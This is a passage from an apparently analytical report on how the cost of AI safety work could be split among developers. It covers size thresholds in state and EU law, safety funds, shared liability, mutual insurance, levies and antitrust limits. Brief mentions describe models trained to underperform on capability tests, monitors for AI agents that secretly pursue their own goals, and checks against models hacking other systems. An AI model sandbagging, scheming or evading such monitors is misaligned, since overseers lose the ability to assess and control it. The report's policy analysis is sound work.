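An equal split costs at most 36 percent more than the minimum here, while dividing the work by revenue can cost more than four times the minimum. Suppose a regulator knows that either Large or Small is the cheapest, as in the first and last columns, but not which. The 6:3:1 rule then has a lower expected cost than an equal split only if the regulator is at least 81 percent sure that Large is the cheapest.

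Large could still pay most of the bill even if Small can do the work most cheaply and Large should do the least of it. With cost shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, Large would spend 12.5 on its own work and pay Small another 40.

### Whether large developers remove risk more cheaply

A large developer can spread the cost of a safeguard over more users. Suppose a filter costs $10 million to build and prevents half of a model's accidents. If a large developer would otherwise have 200 accidents a year, the filter prevents 100 of them in its first year, at a cost of $100,000 each. A small developer that would otherwise have 20 accidents pays $1 million for each of the 10 it prevents. Large developers also employ more specialists and can test their most capable models without asking anyone for access.

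But a regulator who wants more safety work needs to know how much the next unit of it would cost each developer. Large may have already built the filter, while Small has not yet run the most basic tests. In the running example, the next unit costs less at Small than at Large when each developer decides alone. A small developer can also copy a published safeguard for much less than it cost to invent. And a more capable model may be harder to make safe, so the developer with the best model could face the highest cost per unit of risk removed.

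It is plausible that larger developers can reduce risk at lower cost than smaller ones, but this is untested because no developer appears to publish what it spends per unit of risk removed. The claim is probably strongest for research and tools that need a large staff, and weakest for routine precautions that a small developer has neglected.

### Stake, risk created and capital

Under the benefit principle, a larger stake is a reason to pay more, but not to do more of the work, because the cheapest way to divide the work depends only on costs. Because of its stake, Large will also do a good deal of safety work unprompted, and charging it for that work adds no safety.

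If large developers create more risk because their models have more users and greater capabilities, the "polluter pays" principle implies that they should pay more. Spending on safety may also be most cost-effective at these developers because each safeguard prevents more accidents, as the filter example shows.

The objection is that larger developers don't always create more risk. A small developer that releases a capable model without safeguards may create more danger than a careful large one. California's legislature acknowledged this in its 2025 law on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. In another finding, the legislature called for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable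 risks", a standard based on risk instead of size.

Large's cheaper capital is a weaker reason for it to do more of the work, because if Small is short of cash, a loan can solve that problem without moving any work to Large.

### Fixed costs of compliance

Some costs, such as hiring an auditor or learning what the law requires, hardly depend on a developer's size. If an audit costs 2 in the running example, it equals 7 percent of Large's go-alone payoff and 26 percent of Small's.

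The same concern comes up in American debates about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports an argument by Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, that inconsistent state rules could cost smaller businesses most and lead some services to leave a state. His group has an interest in this argument because it wants a single national standard, but fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller businesses.

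A heavy burden on Small may still be worth its cost, though. Suppose an audit costs 3 and leads a developer to remove a tenth of its remaining risk at no further expense. Large has 10 units of risk left and Small has 1. Removing one unit is worth 10 to the three developers together, so the audit is worth 10 at Large and 1 at Small, and only Large's audit justifies its cost. If we include the public, removing one unit is worth 100, so the audits are worth 100 and 10, and both justify their cost.

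An exemption for small developers therefore makes more sense when accidents mainly hurt the industry than when they mainly hurt outsiders. The argument from fixed costs applies to audits and paperwork but not to the safeguards themselves, so a regulator could give Small a shorter form while still expecting it to secure its model.

### Revenue, compute, capability and risk

A law that charges developers by size has to say what size means, and each measure gives developers different incentives.

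Revenue is a fair guide to a developer's ability to pay, and accountants already audit it. But a start-up can train a dangerous model before it has any customers, and a large company may earn most of its revenue from something other than AI. A charge on revenue also encourages a developer to sell less rather than to make its model safer.

Training compute is easier to connect to the model itself. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the estimate against the number of chips. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. A developer close to a compute limit therefore has a reason to train more efficiently, which may produce a model just below the limit that is as dangerous as one above it.

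Capability tests track the danger more closely, but their results arrive only after training. If good results bring heavier duties, a developer may test less thoroughly or train the model to do badly. Measured risk is the only one of the four that would reward a developer for making the same model safer. But risk is hard to measure, and charging for it would discourage developers from looking for dangers that might raise their bills.

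A regulator could use compute to decide which developers to examine and an assessment of risk to decide what each must do. The definitions in California's law could change, because the state's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. Compute and revenue do well on those criteria, but capability and risk do badly, even though they are closer to what the law is meant to control.

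Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, a response economists call bunching. Suppose crossing a revenue line of $500 million adds $5 million a year in costs, and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. It would need another $25 million in revenue to cover those costs. A developer that expects to earn between $500 million and $525 million would therefore do better by turning customers away. A developer whose revenue is doubling every year would not do this, because it would soon outgrow that range.

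A charge that rises gradually avoids this. If a developer paid 1 percent of its revenue above $500 million, the first $1 million above that threshold would cost it $10,000. Gradual increases work better for payments than for duties such as audits, which are hard to impose in small amounts.

### Size thresholds in current law

California, New York and Illinois have adopted almost identical thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test for these duties.

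| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue for heavier duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | None | August 2025 |

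Under the state laws, every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. The revenue figure includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid these extra requirements by splitting itself in two.

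In the EU, the compute threshold creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and regulators can also designate models below it.

These laws use size mainly to decide who must report and who must follow a published plan. None of them specifies how much risk a developer must remove. The clearest case of charging by size is the fee in the New York State Senate's published bill to amend the RAISE Act, which makes large frontier developers pay the regulator's running costs "in pro rata shares". Illinois charges a similar fee. These fees cover administration, not safety work at other developers.

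The maximum fines in the state laws do not rise with a developer's size. California's limit is $1 million. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and 0.002 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

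California's revenue threshold was partly a political compromise. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill originally set the threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. To address opponents' concerns, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and excluded models below the compute threshold. Raising the revenue threshold spared developers with revenues between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties, whatever risk their models posed.

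A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue test would still limit the heavier duties to richer developers. But many of the newly covered models might by then be well behind the frontier, and a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below the threshold.

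Other American proposals use the same thresholds. A Utah bill that failed in the state senate included both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also starts at 10²⁶ operations. By late November its sponsors were rewriting it so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A shared threshold simplifies compliance, but a mistake in it would affect every state.

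### A fixed share of the budget

If every developer must spend the same percentage of its budget on safety, developers with larger budgets spend more, and the rule needs no size threshold. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, so that this spending is comparable to spending on capabilities.

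Requiring developers to spend the same percentage of their budgets on safety wastes less money than dividing the safety work by size. Suppose the three developers' budgets, like their revenues, are in the proportions 80:15:5, and each spends the same percentage on safety. They would need to spend 93.4 in total to remove 17.5 units of risk, compared with 106.4 if a regulator divided the work in those proportions. If Small rather than Large could reduce risk most cheaply, the totals would be 171.6 and 399.3. Under a spending rule, a developer that finds risk reduction expensive removes less risk, whereas dividing the work requires it to remove a fixed amount whatever the cost.

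This arithmetic doesn't favor a third over a tenth or a half. The right total depends on how much safety work is worth to the public and how quickly it becomes more expensive, and neither is known. If budgets grow faster than the supply of good safety researchers, much of the extra money may add little safety. A broad category such as "safety and ethical use" also lets a developer count product improvements it would have paid for anyway. If developers are racing, a larger required share may lead them to race faster, judging by Gan's model, which would cancel part of the benefit.

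OpenAI's experience shows how such a promise can fail. In July 2023 the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

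Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety compute would not have grown with the company, because the 20 percent applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total three years later. The announcement also included no way for outsiders to check how much compute the team had received. To work, a share rule must specify what the percentage applies to and when the developer must spend it, and someone outside the company must be able to check that the developer has complied.

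### When a burden on the leader helps a riskier rival

A charge on a large developer can increase the total risk if it sends customers to a less careful one. Suppose a large developer's model causes one serious accident per million uses and a small developer's causes four. Customers use the large developer's model 80 million times a year and the small developer's 5 million times, so there are 100 accidents a year. If the charge raises the large developer's prices and 10 million uses move to the small developer, the total rises to 130. The large developer would have to cut its accident rate by 43 percent to bring the total back to 100. If the small developer's model were the safer one, the same charge would reduce accidents even if the large developer didn't make its model any safer.

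Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* is the closest thing to a direct study of whether policy should favour the stronger developer. Its authors changed the price of compute instead of imposing a safety burden. Each developer in their model divides its compute between safety, x, and performance, y. The results are

performance p = B·y^β and safety s = A·x^α/p^θ.

Here s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. A developer with a higher B is more productive, so it gets more performance from the same compute. The parameter θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

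For example, if α and β are both one half and a developer doubles both uses of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. When developers are identical, more expensive compute therefore makes disaster less likely only if θ exceeds α/β, which is 1 in this case.

The paper then examines which of two developers a government should subsidise when one is more productive. In its illustration, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halves the price of compute. When either developer could cause a disaster, the answer depends on θ.

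- When θ was low, subsidising the less productive developer was safer than subsidising the more productive one. Both were willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap would have pushed the weaker one to cut corners.
- When θ was moderately high, the safest policy was to subsidise only the more productive developer. Its larger lead relieved the pressure to compete, so it spent more on safety.
- When θ was higher still, the more productive developer remained the better one to subsidise, but giving no subsidy at all was safest.

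If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is safer whenever θ is above −1. That includes every case where better performance makes safety harder, and some where it makes safety easier. In the model, a subsidy large enough to leave every rival unable to compete also makes disaster very unlikely, but only if the prize for winning is fixed, because a developer that always gains from better performance would keep pursuing it even without rivals.

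These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, so they are regularities, not theorems. Nobody has measured θ for real AI systems. Jensen's shorter account, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous, because the developer behind may give up safety to catch up. A size charge that narrows a wide lead to a small one could create the same danger.

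However, the model doesn't support exempting safer leaders in every case. A companion post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, considers a developer that is both more productive and more worried about disaster than its rival. Charging this developer more for compute was safer when θ was low or high, and charging it less was safer only at values in between. The post suggests that a developer more worried about disaster gives up less safety when its costs rise, but notes that the result may depend on the assumption that even a developer that loses the race can cause a disaster.

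These findings concern a price that a developer pays whether or not it is careful. Jensen's shorter account suggests that a discount for passing a safety audit would probably work much better, because it would reward safety directly. A charge on the leader also differs from a pause by the leader, which can be worthwhile if the follower stops racing once it has caught up.

### Rules that apply only to downstream firms

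Charging only the smaller firms that adapt a large developer's model can also go wrong. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider of a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts it for a particular use. The provider first raises safety from 0 to β₀, and the firm then raises it to β₁. They share a revenue of r·β₁, with a fraction δ (delta) going to the provider. Their payoffs are

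provider: δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²

firm: (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)².

Suppose the two developers share revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the downstream firm, but not the provider, to ensure a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the provider can now do nothing and rely on the firm to meet the standard. The firm then pays the whole cost of reaching 0.49, which is slightly less safe than before. It makes only 0.005, while the provider's payoff rises to 0.245.

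In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the provider does better by continuing to invest. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the provider contributes only enough to keep the firm from leaving the market, so the firm makes no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always a weak minimum that backfires in this way when the two share revenue and have quadratic costs of this form. The provider cuts back because the law requires the firm to make up the difference, whereas in Tsoy's model the downstream firms cut back when the provider does more.

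Setting standards for both companies can avoid the problem. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the firm must bring the product to 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both would have liked to promise this much work, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise. Laufer and colleagues also prove that a small enough increase in both standards above the unregulated levels always leaves both companies better off.

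This supports giving the provider, often the larger company, its own duty, but it does not support exempting every smaller firm. A bank that adapts an AI model for its customers may be far larger than the start-up that trained it, so a rule for providers will not always fall on the larger company. The economic model also depends on safer products earning more revenue, and it leaves out harm to people who never use them. Safeguards against rare disasters may earn no revenue, so without regulation both companies might do almost nothing to provide them. A weak standard would then displace little voluntary work.

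## Arrangements for sharing the cost

Current law uses size thresholds to decide which developers have duties, and each of those developers pays for its own compliance. Other arrangements would collect money from several developers and spend it on safety, or make one developer pay for another's accidents. Apart from pooled research funds, nearly all of these are still proposals.

### A pooled research fund

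Four competing developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have paid into the AI Safety Fund since October 2023. The fund is now run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists a total of more than $10 million, including gifts from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The page doesn't give a formula for contributions or a breakdown by donor, so outsiders can't work out what share each company paid.

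Independent researchers do the work that the AI Safety Fund pays for. When the Frontier Model Forum launched the fund, it said in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* that most of the money would go to new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second round of grants gave more than $5 million to 11 of the more than 100 groups that applied. One is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own, and another is comparing how well people handle cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

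A fund like this can buy work that no developer would pay for alone. Suppose outside researchers could remove a unit of risk for 8 in the running example. Large would gain only 6 from it, so it wouldn't pay for the work alone. If the three developers split the price in proportion to benefit, they would pay 4.8, 2.4 and 0.8, and all of them would gain. But Small could drop out, because the unit is worth 9 to Large and Medium together and they would still buy it. Medium couldn't, because the fund would collapse without it. A voluntary fund can therefore survive some free riding, as long as the members whose contributions are essential know that they are.

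Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and the Forum names neither as a contributor to the fund. This is consistent with free riding, but the fund already existed when they joined, so perhaps nobody asked them to contribute.

The fund is also small, with a total equal to 2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the state laws' heavier duties begin. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The donors' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. In September 2026, the Forum's news list showed nothing about the fund after December 2025. The companies may have stopped adding money, but the lack of news doesn't prove that.

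The UK government runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, through its AI Security Institute. The project had over £27 million for research by February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT). OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, along with charities and public bodies from Canada, Australia and Britain. The project also gives researchers computing power and advice, which may matter as much as money to a university group.

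Both funds suit research whose results everyone can use, but they give a developer no reason to put better safeguards on its own model. A committee that chooses among grant applications also can't move work from Small to Large.

### Paying for a rival's catastrophe

A company that can't pay for all the harm it does has too little reason to prevent it. If an accident causes $100 billion in harm and the company has only $20 billion, the victims bear the remaining $80 billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading developers should pay what the responsible one can't.

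Friedman's proposal is modeled on guaranty associations, through which insurers in an American state help to pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might combine its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. The agency that insures American bank deposits also uses a formula to set what it charges banks.

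Suppose a regulator has scored the risk from Large, Medium and Small at 50, 30 and 20, and Small then causes 500 of damage but can pay only 100. Large and Medium would cover the remaining 400 in proportion to their scores, so Large would pay 250 and Medium 150. The victims would receive the full 500 instead of 100.

The effect on safety work is less direct. If Small makes the accident one percentage point less likely, it saves itself an expected 1, the same as without the scheme. But Large now saves 2.5 and Medium 1.5. Large and Medium therefore have a reason to inspect Small, give it better tools or pay for its safeguards, which is why Friedman expects them to share alignment methods. Small's own incentive changes only if they act. To do that, they need to see how Small guards its models, which Small may not want to show competitors.

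The obvious objection is moral hazard, taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. In the example, Small would then lose its 100 in an accident whether or not the others shared the cost. If they started paying once Small had lost 50, making the accident one percentage point less likely would reduce Small's expected loss by only 0.5 instead of 1.

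Friedman nevertheless sees a case for an earlier trigger, because bankruptcy could stop valuable safety research or let someone less scrupulous acquire a developer's staff and technology. The developer could then treat the money as a loan and repay it over time. Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, since judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay the damages they owe, leave the public to bear their losses. Friedman adds that rivals, if they bore those losses instead, could at least monitor the company. This is a good reply if rivals are in fact able to do so.

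The formula is a bigger weakness than moral hazard. Compute, parameters and revenue all measure size, so a developer that made the same model safer would owe no less. Friedman warns in the same article that a fixed parameter threshold may miss small but dangerous models. A formula that counts parameters would undercharge the developers of such models.

The scheme also works worst when the largest developer fails. If Large left 400 unpaid, Medium would owe 240 and Small 160, which is more than Small has, so one bankruptcy could cause another. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No group of AI companies could pay for a catastrophe of that size, even if courts still functioned well enough to collect. And if courts seldom find developers liable, there will be little for the others to cover.

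### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

With insurance, developers would pay before an accident happens. Trout thinks alternatives such as Friedman's needlessly duplicate insurance, because insurers already know how to price risks and inspect customers. Trout prefers a narrow law that would require a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The law would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, so a developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself.

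Members would pay premiums based on their individual risk. The mutual could inspect members, refuse to cover careless ones, and make each pay the first part of any loss. It could also fund research and share the results with every member. A mutual has more reason to fund such research than a single developer does, because it saves money whenever any member has fewer accidents.

Whether insurance leads to more safety work depends on how the premium changes as developers do more of it. In the running example, suppose the mutual covers some or all of the three developers' accident losses. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Trout.

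| Cover and premium | Large's effort | Medium's effort | Small's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| Half of losses, fixed premium | 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 3.875 |
| Half of losses, discount for risk removed | 8 | 3.25 | 1.375 | 12.625 |
| All losses, discount for risk removed | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

With a fixed premium, insurance halves safety work because each developer bears only half of its losses. Discounts for safety work reverse this. Under full cover, each unit of risk reduction saves the mutual 10 in claims, so it can take 10 off the premium of whichever developer did the work. Each developer then keeps reducing risk until its marginal cost is 10, and the three reach the joint optimum. The mutual breaks even on the discounts because they total 175 and it pays 175 less in claims. If each developer's premium before discounts equalled its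 expected losses, the payoffs would be 50, 25 and 12.5, and all three would do better than alone.

This is the best result of any arrangement here, but it depends on the mutual being able to measure how much risk each developer has removed. Insurers learn this from claims, and there have been no claims for AI catastrophes. Insurance also normally covers legal liability, while much of a developer's loss after an accident comes from losing customers. If the mutual covers only liability, its discounts will reflect only that part of the loss.

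Trout notes that some insurers elsewhere have charged too little to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Trout prefers a single mutual to a competitive market partly because it wouldn't have to win customers from other insurers. But the mutual would be owned by the companies it inspects. If they all found strict inspections inconvenient, they could vote for a more relaxed manager, and everyone else would bear any harm the insurance didn't cover.

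Trout doesn't expect AI developers to form a mutual insurer without a law. Friedman is more hopeful that being liable for one another's accidents would lead them to set one up. Large American law firms already insure one another through a mutual, even though they compete. Friedman suggests basic cover for developers that meet minimum standards and more cover for those that exceed them.

### Taxes and a superfund

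Developers don't have to consent to a tax, so the participation constraints no longer matter. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate people AI makes worse off, and to pay for regulators. They also note that Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. A safety levy may therefore be easier to enact than a safety rule.

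The following American proposals mostly have aims other than sharing the cost of safety. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tax large AI companies once, in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposes a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, with contributions from technology companies. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. None of these measures pays developers to reduce risk, and a one-time tax gives a company no reason to be more careful if the amount doesn't depend on what it does later.

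A government could combine a levy with a fixed payment per unit of risk removed, based on the equal-marginal-cost rule. In the running example, a payment of 5.57 per unit brings the total risk removed to 17.5 units and costs the government 97.5. Suppose it raises this money from the three developers in proportion to their revenue.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 11.57 | 4.29 | 1.64 |
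| Cost of its work | 66.9 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| Payment received | 64.5 | 23.9 | 9.2 |
| Levy | 78.0 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Payoff | 24.5 | 43.4 | 16.4 |

Large ends up with less than the 28.5 it would get alone, so it would reject this as a voluntary agreement, but it would have to pay a tax. The work is still nearly as cheap as it could be, because the levy depends on revenue and the payments depend on risk removed. If the government spent the money on something else, the levy wouldn't make anything safer.

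A superfund makes companies pay for damage after it has happened. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, takes the idea from a Vermont climate law, which requires companies that emitted more than about a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over roughly twenty years to pay a share of what climate change costs the state. For AI, Frazier would charge the developers of the most advanced models and large companies that adopt AI too hastily. Developers might help pay for recovery from cyberattacks that their models made easier, and adopters might contribute to the cost of unemployment. Public authorities would spend the money on repair and adaptation, and developers would do none of that work themselves.

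The cost of harm from AI is difficult to divide among developers because there is no common unit for measuring how much harm each one caused. A state can divide the cost of climate damage in proportion to emissions, since a tonne of carbon does the same harm whichever company emitted it. Frazier thinks the division may be easier for AI than it looks because a few companies dominate the market, but calls tracing attacks to AI "a big assumption". Market share shows which companies have the most users, but it is weak evidence of which were careless.

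A superfund divided by size would raise money for victims but weaken the reason to take care, at least for small developers. If Small caused 500 of damage and the state divided the bill by revenue, Small would pay 25 and Large, which did nothing wrong, would pay 400. Making the accident one percentage point less likely would then save Small 0.25, compared with 1 under ordinary liability. Frazier also expects years of litigation, partly over whether a state may charge companies for conduct that was legal at the time.

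### A fee on cooperation

A mechanism proposed in June 2026 would need neither a government nor donors. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, the intermediary that arranges deals between developers puts its fees into alignment research. The two partners in a deal pay half the fee each. The fee is

r = λ·e^(−λτ)·D·2(k − 1)/μ.

In the formula, D is the damage from a catastrophe, τ is the number of years of safety research before the AI's release, and λ is how fast that research progresses. The chance that the AI is unsafe on release is e^(−λτ). A deal multiplies the partners' combined value by k. If their value normally grows at a rate μ, the deal brings release forward by about 2(k − 1)/μ years, and the partners pay for the added chance of catastrophe.

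If two companies are worth $1 trillion each, a deal that adds 1 percent to their value is worth $20 billion. With invented values of 0.5 for λ, 4 years for τ and 20 percent for μ, release comes about five weeks sooner and a catastrophe becomes 0.68 percentage points more likely. The fee is $6.8 billion if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, so the deal is still worth making. If the catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, as the pandemic did, the fee rises to $108 billion, which is more than the deal is worth.

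A smaller deal wouldn't help, because halving the gain also halves the fee. With these numbers, developers make deals only if a catastrophe would cost less than about $3 trillion. The paper's assumption that a deal is worth far more than the fee therefore fails for the worst catastrophes. Preventing deals in those cases may well be right, but it leaves the research fund empty when the danger is greatest.

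Partners who met through the intermediary might also deal directly next time to avoid the fee. According to the paper, they would then lose access to future deals. In the example, each partner would save $3.4 billion by cheating once. A partner that expected one deal a year and valued next year's money at 90 percent of this year's would lose about $60 billion by being excluded. That loss seems large enough to deter cheating, provided the intermediary finds out.

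The paper's most useful result is that if too much of the safety research also makes AI more capable, the extra speed outweighs the extra safety, and arranging more deals can't fix this. Under the stricter of the paper's two ways of adding up safety progress, making a very large number of deals is counterproductive if there is any such overlap. The paper therefore proposes that the intermediary fund only projects whose results have little correlation with general capability tests, but acknowledges that there is no agreed way to judge this for some kinds of research.

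The source of the money is also a problem. If developers rarely make such deals now, as the paper assumes, an intermediary that makes them easier would cause the acceleration it charges for. If the research it funds removes less risk than the deals add, everyone outside the industry is worse off.

### What antitrust law allows

Any voluntary arrangement between rivals must comply with competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, examines which standard applies to safety agreements.

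Joint research is the easiest arrangement to defend under antitrust law. A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason and limits their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, including joint experiments, prototype tests and exchanges of research. A fund that pays independent researchers seems to carry even less legal risk, because it requires very little agreement among the developers. Developers that share a cost must still decide separately how to recover it from customers, and may not agree to add the same safety surcharge to their prices.

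An agreement to slow down is the hard case. Developers might promise to stop work on a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous capability. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, which the 1984 law expressly leaves unprotected. OpenAI's charter raises a similar question because it promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company may stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without an agreement. If developers themselves agreed on one slower speed for everyone, as under Gan's common rule, a court could also object to that as a restriction of output, so such a rule would probably need a law.

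A cautious company may avoid even a legal joint project if it can't predict how antitrust regulators will respond, and this has been harder to predict since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may be the reason, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well. The law hasn't stopped all cooperation, since the Frontier Model Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities since March 2025.

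Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Joint research between competitors is automatically exempt if their combined market share is 25 percent or less and they avoid certain restrictions, such as limits on output. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that share combined, so they would have to show that their agreement met the four general conditions.

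In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies were allowed to discuss the technology, but not to agree to limit how well it would work. Large, Medium and Small would therefore have a much better defence if they agreed to do at least 10, 5 and 2.5 units of safety work than if they agreed to do no more than that.

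Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could extend the 1984 law to pauses that respond to a specific danger, if they are temporary, public and open to review. It could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines that protect safety research, or developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Friedman would include an antitrust exemption in the law establishing shared liability. The matchmaker would need an exemption more than most arrangements, since its threat to exclude developers that deal directly could look like a boycott.

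A compulsory levy avoids most of this, because developers that obey a tax law have not agreed on anything with one another.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Each company promises to

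- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an external auditor or evaluator check them as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

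Under the Accord, the six companies share almost none of the cost of safety. Its text, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company responsible for "its own technology", so each pays for its own controls, staff and auditor. Their one joint task is to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices, which all of them can then use.

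The six companies could save money by sharing more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't provide a common auditor or a single method of testing. If a good set of tests costs $6 million to develop and each company's auditor develops its own, the companies spend $36 million in total. If they shared one set, each would pay $1 million. Separate auditors might notice different problems, though, so some of the duplication would be useful.

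At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to complete a first board review by then. Of these measures, the standards could help most with sharing costs if the companies develop them together and publish them.

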